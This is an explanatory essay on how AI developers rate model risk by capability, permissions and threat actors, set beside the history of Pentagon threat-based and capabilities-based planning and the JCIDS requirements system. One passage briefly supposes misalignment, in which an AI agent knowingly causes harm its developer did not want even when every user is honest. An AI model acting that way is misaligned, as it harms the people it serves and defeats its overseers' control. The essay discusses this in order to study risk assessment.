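# Rating AI risk by what a system could do and by who might misuse it

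## Capability, permissions and threat actors: the three parts of a risk rating

Companies that build the most advanced AI models rate how dangerous each model could be, usually before they release it and sometimes while they are still training it. The rating determines which protections the model needs and how widely the company will offer it. It depends on what the model can do, what tools and access people give it, and who might try to misuse it. American defense planners have argued since the 1990s over a similar question, which is how much to plan around particular enemies. In that decade, the Pentagon began to move from threat-based planning, in which planners choose military forces to beat one or a few named enemies, to capabilities-based planning, in which they choose forces that work against many possible enemies and in many circumstances, within a budget.

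Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to find security flaws in its own programs. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an agent as an AI system that can use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In the company's tests, the agent breaks into well-defended practice networks, so its capability rating is high. In daily work, it can read only one code repository, runs on a machine with no internet connection, and needs an engineer's approval for any change, so its permissions rating is low. The threat actor rating is also low, because only five engineers have accounts and the company has vetted all of them.

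| Arrangement | Capability | Permissions | Threat actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five vetted engineers; one store of code; no internet | High | Low | Low |
| The same engineers; the agent gets internet access and administrator passwords | High | High | Low |
| Anyone can open an account and upload code; no internet | High | Low | High |

The capability column is the same for all three arrangements because they use the same model, but the risks differ. An agent that has the administrator passwords could bring down live systems with a single mistake. When anyone can open an account, a criminal could upload stolen code and ask the model to find its weaknesses. A company that looked only at capability would treat all three arrangements alike and miss these differences.

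### The terms

Developers measure what a model can do with capability evaluations, which test whether and how well an AI system can do a particular task. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes one called VCT, in which a model answers 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about virology laboratory know-how. A model's score depends on how the test is set up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, include auxiliary tools, type of access and computing budget among a test's background conditions. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it can't run code may pass when it can. Capability therefore means what a system can do when given suitable tools for a task, whether or not its owner normally provides them.

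Permissions are the tools, data, network access and authority to act that someone has granted a system. Some papers use the term "affordances" instead. The code-checking agent has permission to read one code repository but not to change it on its own.

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might commit to monitoring conversations in real time once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk without removing the capability, such as training a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes. Removing the dangerous knowledge altogether would be better, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) report in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that researchers have not yet managed this and that it might eliminate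 too many of a model's beneficial uses.

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might use a system to do harm, and analysts describe them by their skill, resources and intent. For example, the research organization RAND sorts the people who might steal a model into five tiers. The second tier includes a lone security professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend.

A threat scenario describes how an actor could use a system to cause a particular harm. In the running example of *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), software developers with no security expertise use an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. Under the paper's approach, an evaluator first identifies the decision that the test will inform, then the scenario, then the capabilities a model would need for the scenario to succeed, and finally the level at which those capabilities become dangerous. Because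 the scenario includes the attacker, a threshold that mentions only the model may still depend on an assumption about who is using it. Replacing the software developers with a professional hacking team would change the threshold.

Uplift is how much more likely an actor is to succeed with the system than with the other means available. Researchers estimate it by giving one group of people a model and a similar group only the ordinary alternatives. Zhang reports a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading language models did about four times as well on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. The participants only answered questions, so the result is evidence about knowledge, which is one of the things an actor needs to succeed.

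### Singer's formula

Defense analysts have long had a short way of putting capability and intent together. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

The formula multiplies capability by intent, so the threat is zero if either factor is zero. If both are scored from 0 to 1, a state with a large nuclear arsenal and no wish to use it against you might score 0.9 for capability and 0 for intent, which makes the threat 0. A group that wants to destroy a city but has no means of doing so also scores 0. If Singer had added the two numbers instead, the nuclear state would score 0.9, and American planners would have to treat Britain's missiles as a threat. When neither factor is zero, an analyst who overestimates either one tenfold overestimates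 the threat tenfold.

Capability is easier to estimate than intent, however. An army takes years to build, and satellites can photograph it, while a government can change its mind in a week. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat went away because intent changed, although Singer had set out to reduce capability by having states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. The intent went away when the Soviet Union fell, but the missiles remained. Anyone who rated the danger by intent alone would have stopped worrying, and would have had little to go on if the intent came back.

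Singer's own proposal also shows that the formula leaves out permissions. Weapons in United Nations custody would still exist, and their former owners might be as hostile as before, but those owners could not reach them. In AI risk terms, their permissions would have changed. Singer's "capability" combines what a weapon can do with whether anyone can reach it. Combining the two matters little when a state owns its arsenal outright, but it matters more for an AI model because the developer can open or close access at any time.

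Recent work on AI risk keeps the multiplication and splits the factors more finely. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected yearly harm from each route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that one success does. They make the calculation once with AI and once without, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Intent now sits mostly in N, since people who wish no harm make no attempts. Capability can raise N as well as P, because a model that automates attacks lets the same criminals try more often. The terms of release come in as a further multiplier, set at 1 for a model that anyone can reach through the developer's public interface. It is lower if the developer admits only vetted users, and it can be higher than 1 if anyone can download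 the model and strip out its protections. Anterola and colleagues chose their values for this multiplier themselves, as illustrations, so the structure is worth more at present than the numbers.

Any formula that multiplies by human intent leaves out harm from misalignment. Shah and colleagues separate misuse, in which the user is the adversary, from misalignment, in which the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. If every user of the code-checking agent is honest, Singer's product is zero, even though the agent itself might still knowingly do damage.

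### What developers have published

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it rates severe risks from its models and what it does about them. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 report by the research nonprofit METR, lists twelve published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia each had one. Zhang found the same twelve on April 21, 2026. Two of the remaining signatories, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The total may have risen since, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

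Most of the twelve frameworks contain what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a stated level of capability, the developer takes stated measures, such as tighter security or a delayed release. The most common trigger is a capability threshold, which METR found in nine of the twelve, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Cohere assesses the likelihood and severity of harm in the setting where a customer uses the model. Nvidia's risk categories depend on capability, intended use and level of autonomy, so its scheme is fairly close to rating permissions.

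Two developers that both use thresholds may still be measuring different things. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on the additional harm to expect from it. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The frameworks also typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk of the kind regulators use in aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the fuller versions that five leading developers had published, and still listed the lack of numerical limits among its criticisms.

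The frameworks describe threat actors much less precisely than capabilities. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the twelve frameworks' sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, gives the most detailed description: someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Other developers write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, the three without capability thresholds, describe no attacker. Zhang objects that several of the same developers promise tests that imitate realistic attackers, but nobody can check that promise without knowing how much time, money and training the attacker has. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also finds that developers have written a good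 deal about what they will do as capability rises, but little about who may obtain it.

### How far the defense comparison goes

Defense planners and AI developers both make commitments before they know whom they will face. A navy orders ships that will serve for decades, against enemies it can only guess at. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot withdraw them if an unexpected kind of user appears. Preparing for a single imagined opponent is risky in both fields. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a civilian example. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not account for covid-19 spreading through people without symptoms. Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem because a developer can decide what it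 will do when a model reaches a given level without forecasting when that will happen.

The comparison with defense planning is imperfect because the two fields differ in whose capability is at issue. A defense planner builds capabilities to meet an opponent's, so having more of them is good, budget aside. An AI developer rates a capability that it is creating and may be about to hand to an opponent, so more capability means more danger. "Capabilities-based" therefore describes a way of choosing what to buy in defense and a way of deciding when to be careful in AI. A finding that the Pentagon's method produced good or bad forces does not directly show whether a threshold identifies dangerous models.

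The developer also has powers that the planner lacks. It can test its own model directly, while a planner has to estimate a rival's forces from outside. It can also refuse some customers, watch how the others use the model, and withdraw access, whereas a defense ministry cannot switch off another country's missiles. These advantages have limits. The machine learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The developer also loses control over access once the weights are public. Its position is then much more like the planner's, because other people have the capability and it cannot take it back.

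Most of the parallels drawn here between force planning and AI risk are inferences from reading the two literatures side by side, though some published work has already made part of the connection. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) proposed a "threat-based approach" to advanced AI, which starts from the adversary's point of view, but it took the idea from computer security. Mengesha and colleagues draw directly on defense planning, citing the RAND analyst Paul Davis's 2002 report on capabilities-based planning. They apply it to governments, asking which powers a state would need across a wide range of AI crises, such as the ability to contain a model already in use. Their pilot covered only 13 of 65 such powers, and they treat the resulting rankings as tentative. The defense analogy fits a government's problem better than a developer's, because a government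 preparing for a crisis, like the Pentagon, is building its own capabilities to meet a danger that comes from someone else.

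## The Pentagon's move from two fixed wars to capabilities-based planning

### Planning around one large enemy

During the Cold War, American planners designed their forces to fight the Soviet Union and expected those forces to cope with anything smaller. The RAND analyst Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), calls this the bounding-threat method and dates it to Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. Planners chose the most demanding enemy they could see, wrote one or two detailed scenarios for war against it, and bought what those scenarios required. Under the Kennedy administration, the United States was to have enough forces for two major wars at once, in Europe and Asia, plus "half a war" in the Western Hemisphere, according to *Threat-based defence planning*, a Canadian comparison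 of several countries' methods by Borzillo, Dumas and colleagues.

Davis calls the method a trick that worked for a long time. Successive defense secretaries knew they would use their forces in wars quite unlike the ones in the plan. The method worked because the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, in most parts of the world. A force that could meet it had some of almost everything, including airlift, submarines and tanks.

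After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no single enemy was large enough to plan around. The 1993 Bottom-Up Review, led by Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defense secretary, instead required forces that could defeat two regional enemies at nearly the same time. Planners took these to be Iraq and North Korea. In 1990 General Colin Powell had suggested planning for generic wars, one in the east and one in the west, without naming any country. According to Davis, Aspin thought this too abstract. Borzillo and colleagues add that Aspin also believed he needed named threats to persuade Congress and the public to pay for the forces.

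The result was what Davis calls a point scenario, a single planning case that fixes details such as the enemies, the warning time and the units on each side in advance. In his sketch of the two-war plan, Iraq threatens Kuwait, mobilizes and invades on set days, American troops deploy and engage on set days, and North Korea begins preparing its own invasion while they are busy. The actual Iraqi and North Korean armies were rather small for the purpose, so planners in the 1990s assumed larger ones than seemed likely to exist.

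Davis argues that assuming a larger enemy left other assumptions very favorable, even though it looked cautious. A large army takes time to assemble, so a scenario with a large enemy usually includes plenty of warning. In a familiar place, American forces would have stocked bases and working ports. A smaller force that attacked without warning, somewhere with no American base, might be harder to stop, but planners never tested the two-war plan against that case. No single scenario can be the worst case in every respect, because making it harder in one way tends to make it easier in another.

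The two-war standard also gave the armed services a way to defend what they already had. A service that can choose the scenario can pick one in which the weapons it prefers are necessary. Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, quotes a commission that Congress set up in 1997, which worried that the standard had become "a means of justifying the current force structure". The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) describes the same habit in the services' own studies, which often argued for replacing existing ships and aircraft with newer ones of the same kind.

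### The 2001 review

Congress requires the Pentagon to review its strategy and forces every four years. In the foreword to the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote that a central aim of the review had been to move from a "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one. He reasoned that the United States could not know which country, group of countries or non-state actor would threaten it decades later, or where and when an attack would come, but it could anticipate the weapons and methods an enemy might use. Planning should therefore focus more on "how an adversary might fight" than on who the adversary was. The Pentagon applied similar reasoning to missile defense.

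Officials had largely finished the review before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Rumsfeld presented the attacks as confirmation of it. The attacks support his claim that an enemy could surprise the United States in a way its main planning scenarios left out, but they are much weaker evidence that a capabilities-based force would have done better. Anticipating a kind of attack is useful only if someone then funds a defense against it. Davis mentions that war games in the early 1990s had already included attacks on American soil, and that this did not prevent September 11.

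Rumsfeld's argument also depends on how far ahead the planner is looking. An officer writing a war plan for next year knows fairly well which countries are hostile and what weapons they have, but someone choosing an aircraft that will fly for 40 years does not. The review's reasoning is therefore much stronger for long-term purchases than for current operations, and several later disputes were about which of the two should get the money.

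The immediate change was smaller than the announcement suggested. *Quadrennial Review Shifts Transformation to High Gear* (Garamone, 2001), a Pentagon news story, reported that the military would stay about the same size while parts of it were reorganized. The Pentagon also kept planning for two wars, though its standard no longer named the enemies. By Hoffman's account, the 2001 standard was to defeat two enemies swiftly and one of them decisively, which could include replacing its government.

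### How Davis's method works

Davis published his monograph a few months after the review to show how the Pentagon could carry out an idea it had only outlined. He begins by naming plausible conflicts without describing them, and offers a list of 15 as an illustration. It includes conflicts with Iraq and North Korea, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, a war between India and Pakistan, and an intervention against drug lords in Latin America. Some entries name no country, such as an intervention in "the next Kosovo". The list helps planners notice possibilities they might otherwise miss, but Davis says it has little analytical use beyond that.

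The planner then looks for missions that recur across the list and need attention from senior leaders. Davis picks seven, including halting an invading army quickly, destroying mobile missile launchers, and stopping the killing in a small conflict. He leaves out air superiority because the Air Force will work on it without prompting from the defense secretary. Each mission specifies what a commander would have to accomplish, such as stopping tanks, and leaves open whether aircraft, missiles or ground troops do it.

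Each mission then has to work in many different circumstances. Davis calls the full set of circumstances a design space and divides it into six categories:

- the political and military context, including warning time and which allies take part
- each side's objectives and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how effective those forces really are, given their training and morale
- the environment, such as terrain and weather
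- other assumptions in the model, such as how fast an army moves

"Iraq invades Kuwait" is one entry on the list of conflicts, but it covers thousands of possible wars once a planner varies all six. In one, Iraq gives two weeks' warning and the neighboring states open their airfields. In another, there is a day's warning and Iraq has frightened the neighbors into refusing access. Davis thought that by 2002 the Pentagon had made good progress with its lists but very little with varying the circumstances. Borzillo and colleagues report that the 1997 review had already considered 45 scenarios, but according to Davis, the big studies that affected spending continued to use a few point scenarios, each worked out in great detail.

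Planners next test each option, which might be a new weapon, a headquarters or a way of organizing troops, across the design space. Davis recommends using simple models with perhaps a dozen variables, because an analyst can run them thousands of times, and checking the results with more detailed models and war games. The results show where in the design space the option succeeds, struggles or fails. A robust option succeeds across a large part of it. An option that does very well in the standard scenario but fails when the warning time drops by three days is less attractive than the standard scenario alone would suggest.

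### Stopping an invasion within 100 kilometers

Davis's main example is an armored invasion that American forces must halt within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 km a day, which gives the defenders very little time:

100 km ÷ 40 km per day = 2.5 days

100 km ÷ 100 km per day = 1 day

Heavy forces that travel by sea would arrive far too late. In Davis's account of planning for the Persian Gulf, sealift delivered its forces over the first month to six weeks. The aircraft, munitions, command posts and surveillance needed to stop the invasion must therefore be working essentially on the first day of the war, unless something slows the attacker down. The Pentagon can measure how many hours or days it takes to set up a competent joint headquarters after a warning. Davis found that the obstacles were mostly organizational,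 so a standing headquarters might do more for this mission than another squadron of aircraft.

To see what else the mission needs, Davis and two colleagues varied five quantities: the attacker's speed, the number of armored vehicles that must be destroyed to stop the attack, the number of days enemy air defenses keep American aircraft away, the number of vehicles each aircraft destroys per day, and the number of aircraft in the region at the start. Their summary chart uses two values of each, so it covers 32 combinations.

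Many of the combinations fail because the aircraft start too late. If air defenses hold them off for five days, even the slower attacker, at 35 km a day, covers 175 km before the first strike, more than the 100 km it needs. Half of the combinations include that delay, so half fail whatever the aircraft can do afterwards. With a delay of only one day, an attacker moving at 70 km a day needs about ten more hours to cover the remaining 30 km. Davis gives one example of the conditions for success: a slow attacker, air defenses beaten within a day, an attack that collapses after 1,000 losses, at least four vehicles destroyed per aircraft per day, and the equivalent of at least 100 F-16s in place at the start. He concludes that the goal is feasible but hard to reach.

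The figure of 1,000 vehicles depends on the enemy's morale as well as its size. It could represent a fifth of the vehicles in a five-division attack by poorly motivated troops, or half of those in a two-division attack by determined ones. The two armies are equally hard to stop by this measure, although the first would seem much more dangerous to a planner who counted only tanks. The example is still tied to a region, since Davis's variables suit the deserts of Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and he notes that some would change for Korea.

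### Choosing within a budget

The last part of the method compares options for different missions against one another, because almost any improvement looks worthwhile if its cost is ignored. Davis illustrates this with a scorecard for which he invented all the numbers, including the costs. Each option gets a score from 0 to 10 for its value in two classes of conflict, for managing the force, and for reassuring allies and deterring enemies. The existing force scores 5 in every category.

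| Option | Overall score | Cost ($ billion) | Score divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package of small guided bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 |

The bombs and the fighters have the same overall score, but the fighters cost twelve times as much. Davis divides the whole score by the cost, so even an option that added nothing would get some credit for being cheap. Dividing only the improvement over the existing force by the cost avoids this and keeps the options in the same order, although the headquarters and the brigades then score almost the same.

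The ranking also depends on how much weight each column gets, and no calculation can settle that. Davis suggests ranking the options from about three respectable points of view, such as that of someone worried about next year's wars and that of someone worried about a strong enemy in 20 years. If an option ranks near the top each time, the Pentagon can buy it without first agreeing on the weights. If its rank changes a lot, senior leaders have to make a strategic judgment.

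Davis rejects multiplying the probability of each war by its consequences as a way to decide how much force is enough, since some wars are unlikely precisely because the United States is prepared for them. If planners decide that an invasion is unlikely and cut the forces that deter it, it may become likely. Estimates of AI misuse have a similar problem. The number of attempts, a factor in the formula of Anterola and colleagues, may be small because criminals expect a model to refuse or its developer to catch them. A count made under those conditions is poor evidence of how many would try without the safeguards.

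### Threats within capabilities-based planning

Capabilities-based planning still considers threats, despite its name, and Davis thought that contrasting it with threat-based planning was a "red herring". He wrote that nobody seriously proposed spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility of some threat. Threats appear throughout his invasion example, in the attacker's speed, size, morale and air defenses, but he opposed depending on one large threat, represented by one or a very few point scenarios. The National Research Council also concluded that the earlier work's fault lay more in its point scenarios than in its use of threats.

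Davis also grants that planners need specific scenarios. People think harder about a war that could really happen, and some problems only become visible on a map. But he warns against treating an example as the requirement, which he had seen happen. He was lead author of a 1979 Pentagon study of the Persian Gulf that used an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as its example. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, planners switched to defending Iran and focused on that too heavily until Dick Cheney, as defense secretary, revived attention to Iraq. Meanwhile the Pentagon had bought supply ships stationed near the region, fast sealift and spare parts for transport aircraft. These would have been useful in either war, and the Pentagon used them against Iraq in 1991. Davis is describing his own work, and his team had picked the right country from the start, so the case is more favorable to his method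 than a typical one.

An AI capability threshold that assumes one kind of attacker is also what Davis calls a point scenario. Testing the same model with a novice, a trained chemist and a well-funded team would be closer to what he recommends.

Homeland security planners had to decide how much to specify about an enemy they knew little about. Goss (2005), in *Building a Contingency Menu*, suggested that they consider how any group could attack, and fill in the details with information from threat assessment and scenario planning. Traditional threat assessment focuses on who the enemy is, which did not get far with al-Qaeda because nobody knew how many cells it had or where they would strike. Scenario planning focuses on what might happen. The Pentagon tried this in a series of exercises in 2002, but the participants could not agree on which scenarios were likely. They settled on nine very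 broad ones, such as an attack on a port, and then spent much of their time arguing about them.

For each route of attack, such as by land or by ballistic missile, planners arrange the possible attacks on a line from smallest to largest. Intelligence analysts then mark the minimum, the maximum and the most likely level. For missiles, the minimum is above zero because a launch could happen by accident, and the maximum is well below the combined arsenals of every nuclear state. Senior leaders separately mark the level they will pay to defend against. In one of Goss's invented examples, analysts rate the three smallest of eight kinds of land attack as the most likely. Leaders could fund defenses against those three and have planners write unfunded contingency plans for the other five. They could also accept more risk or spend more.

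Goss argues that a planner preparing for a truck bomb has little need to know which group recruited the driver. That is reasonable for barriers and guards, which work the same way against any driver. Analysts still use information about particular groups to place the marks. If a group has trained engineers and money, they move the most likely point up the line. Goss also admits that his method doesn't help predict where and when an attack will come, and that planners need more specific intelligence for that. The method's main advantage is that it separates the estimate from the decision. Analysts estimate how large an attack to expect, and leaders decide how much protection to buy, so either group can change its answer without presenting the change as the other's.

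### Objections and replies

Four years after the review, the National Research Council found that the government still had no official definition of capabilities-based planning, so the council used Davis's. The review had also left unclear whose capabilities planners should start from. The Department of Defense proposed to anticipate the capabilities an enemy might use and, a few lines later, to identify those American forces would need. Both are sensible to list, but they can lead to different purchases. A planner who starts from an enemy's new fighter may ask for a better fighter, while one who starts from the mission of protecting an airfield may ask for missiles, concrete shelters or a second airfield. Davis clearly meant planners to start from the mission and treat the enemy's weapons as part of the circumstances, but this was one analyst's reading and had no official force.

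Michael Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel, attacked the method more broadly in USNI News in 2015, arguing that it had "effectively preempted strategy development" by replacing real countries with a nameless collection of weapons. Such an enemy has no territory, allies, aims or preferred way of fighting, so nobody can work out how to exploit its weaknesses. He gave the example of a short-range stealth fighter, which could be an excellent aircraft on a European battlefield in 1990, with many protected airfields close to the front. In a war with China, range and payload matter much more than stealth, because the distances are enormous and the only viable base for short-range fighters, Okinawa, is within reach of a massive Chinese missile force.

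Johnson (2022), in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I*, gives the example of a missile that can fly a thousand miles. Launched from NATO territory, it can reach Moscow, which might alarm Russia enough to escalate a war, but launched from Guam, it would fall short of China. A planner who knows the place and the enemy may decide to buy two missiles with different ranges, and can work out how many of each to buy. Johnson writes that without that information, the only possible answers are "longer range" and "more weapons".

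These examples count against the 2001 review more than against Davis. Rumsfeld wanted planners to think less about where a war might occur, and a planner who followed this literally could well buy the wrong fighter. Davis's list of conflicts includes an attack on Taiwan, and his design space covers terrain, warning and whether neighboring states will lend their airfields. An analyst who varied those factors properly would find that a short-range aircraft fails over much of the Pacific. This defense assumes that someone carries out the full analysis, which Davis says the Pentagon rarely did.

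Johnson's further objection, which is harder to answer, is that no weapon is ever good enough when the opponent is a mixture of the best technology anyone might own in 20 years. Each imagined enemy weapon justifies a better American one, which planners then assume the enemy will try to match. With a real enemy, planners can measure what it has, work out what would beat it, and stop there. Davis relies on the budget to force choices, but a budget limits only total spending, and planners can't tell from it whether a particular missile already has enough range.

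Johnson also thinks the method favored small numbers of expensive precision weapons, on the assumption that wars would be short. Hoffman reports war games over Taiwan in which the United States ran out of critical precision munitions in less than a week. This fits Johnson's complaint, although tight budgets and limited factory capacity could cause the same shortage under any planning method. Pietrucha's claim about deterrence has a similar weakness. He lists opponents that American technology failed to deter after 2001, including the Taliban, Russia in Ukraine, and China in the South China Sea. But deterrence also failed under the earlier method, when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 while the Pentagon still planned against named enemies.

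Both sides cite the 1991 Gulf War as evidence. Pietrucha points to AirLand Battle, the doctrine that the US Army introduced in 1981 after studying how the Soviet army would attack Central Europe. It shaped the Army's training and equipment, and the resulting force beat Iraq quickly. *Threats or Capabilities?*, a 2009 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, emphasizes the F-117 stealth aircraft, one of several weapons that the Pentagon had started developing in the late 1970s. These weapons were useful in the war even though neither Cheney nor the senators at his March 1989 confirmation hearing had mentioned Iraq as a possible enemy.

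Tony Balasevicius, writing in 2016 for the Mackenzie Institute, a Canadian security think tank, explains why a plan for fighting the Soviet Union worked against Iraq. Iraq used Soviet doctrine, so its army attacked in the successive waves that AirLand Battle was meant to break up. On his account, AirLand Battle worked because American planners understood a way of fighting, which is what Rumsfeld later wanted planners to study. But they had learned it by studying one particular army in detail for years. The war therefore supports studying particular enemies closely, but gives little support to the idea that a plan must be written for the same enemy it is used against.

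A more practical concern was that the Pentagon might lose some public support by moving away from a threat-based approach. Aspin worried about this in 1993, and in 2009 General James Mattis suggested that it might have happened. Taxpayers can see why they need tanks if there is a hostile army across a border, but "a portfolio of capabilities" is harder to justify to them. This is a reason to explain a budget with concrete examples, but it doesn't show that the examples should determine what the military buys. Davis's account of the 1990s suggests that officials find it hard to use such examples without also basing purchases on them.

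By 2017 some analysts objected to the terms themselves. *Bad Idea*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the argument "a largely false debate". Both methods assess threats, but they differ in how many they examine. The wars of the 2000s had also differed from those the narrower method planned for. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the reverse of the planning scenario, and then fought long wars against insurgents that the 1990s plans left out. *Bad Idea* puts much of the blame on the 2001 review for describing the idea so badly, and concludes that the label can't be saved. It considers it more useful to ask how to divide money between gaps the military already knows about and dangers that may appear later.

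Few of the critics wanted to go back to two scripted wars, so that argument works against only a few of them. Pietrucha wanted to plan against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and to treat each as a separate problem with its own geography and politics. Davis could accept most of that, but they would still disagree about enemies outside those four, for which Pietrucha's approach makes little provision.

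### The return of named enemies

Critics of Rumsfeld complained that he shortchanged troops in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of advanced systems such as the F-22. The columnist Ralph Peters compared this to buying flood insurance while the house is on fire. Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld in December 2006 with both wars still under way, had little interest in hypothetical wars and wanted to plan against "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations". As a result, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Gates planned in 2009 to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army, and the Air Force was turning towards drones and propeller-driven aircraft suited to fighting insurgents. Officials preparing the next quadrennial review made heavy use of scenarios that named countries.

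The editors replied with a list of surprises: the Gulf War, Kosovo, September 11, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. They recommended a mixture of the two approaches. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, which had much to lose from Gates's priorities, but the list is fair. Not all of it supports Rumsfeld, since the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival came after his review, which shows that surprises continued after the Pentagon adopted the new approach.

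Over the next few years, the case for planning without a named enemy weakened because there were now plausible candidates. The defense analyst Krepinevich (2015) told the Senate in October 2015 that three revisionist powers in three regions posed a far larger challenge than the minor powers and radical groups behind much of the earlier planning. Balasevicius argued the following year that capabilities-based planning had been reasonable when there was no identifiable enemy, but that Western countries should return to threat-based planning because Russia, China and the Islamic State now provided clear benchmarks. Johnson likewise calls capabilities-based planning unavoidable after the Cold War and says that it led to useful research, but thinks that its time has passed.

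The Islamic State, which is on Balasevicius's own list, lost nearly all its territory within three years, far less time than it takes to design and build a fighter jet or a warship. Russia and China have held up better as planning assumptions. A named enemy is most useful for buying long-lived equipment when it is large and likely to remain hostile for decades, as the Soviet Union was. Even then, planners may be wrong about the kind of war they will have to fight.

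The 2018 National Defense Strategy made the change official. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Thomas (2018) said that it made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's top priority for planning both forces and operations. He called this a potential "sea-change" if the Pentagon implemented it seriously. *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Colby, 2019) described a fundamental shift in the armed forces' orientation. The strategy also replaced the standard of winning two regional wars at once with a focus on defeating one major power.

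Borzillo and colleagues conclude that the 2018 US strategy kept capabilities-based planning even as it named enemies and paid more attention to particular threats. They find similar mixtures among American allies. Australia continued to plan by capability but gave priority to its own region because of concerns about China, which its official documents never called a threat. France kept the approach while naming its adversaries more openly. Israel, which has fought its neighbors repeatedly and has limited resources, plans against specific regional enemies. In the United States, the requirements system that the Pentagon built on the capabilities-based idea in 2003 stayed in place until 2025.

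Hoffman reports that the two-war argument has returned, with critics faulting both the 2018 strategy and its 2022 successor for not providing a military that could defeat two major powers simultaneously. He objects that announcing a two-war standard does not provide the money to meet it. Congress might end up with a large force that has about 70 percent of the people and 70 percent of the modern equipment it needs, and is unready for either war. He would first rank missions, such as defending the homeland and deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and then divide the available money among them.

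## The Pentagon's capability requirements system, 2003 to 2025

The Pentagon created the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, in 2003 to put the 2001 review's capabilities-based approach into practice. It hoped to do something close to ranking needs and then dividing the money among them. Until 2018 every major weapon program was supposed to pass through JCIDS, and in 2025 the Pentagon decided to abolish it. Auditors examined the system several times before that decision, so there are figures on what happened when officials applied the approach to real purchases.

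Under the system JCIDS replaced, each armed service developed weapons to counter specific threats. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) that requirements often came from a service's own vision of the future, and that the weapons duplicated one another or could not work together. Rumsfeld complained in a 2002 memo that the old system "continues to require things that ought not to be required" and overlooked things the forces needed.

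### How a need became a program

Under JCIDS, a sponsor had to show that the armed forces could not do something important before it could propose a weapon. The sponsor was usually one of the services. It could also be a defense agency or a combatant command, which is a headquarters that runs military operations in one region or in one field, such as transport. A major program went through five steps:

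1. The sponsor compared what the forces could do with what their missions required, and identified a gap.
2. It described the gap in an "initial capabilities document", with a ranked list of possible solutions. These could include changes in training or policy as well as new equipment.
3. A gatekeeper on the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the document to a board that specialized in a field such as logistics. The board reviewed it and made a recommendation.
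4. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council decided whether to validate the document, which meant accepting that the need was real.
5. The sponsor compared the alternatives, chose a system, and wrote a "capability development document" that set out how well the system had to perform. The council had to validate this as well before development began.

The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs leads the council, and the vice chiefs of the services are its other members, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). Most of the officers who judged the proposals therefore came from the services that wrote them.

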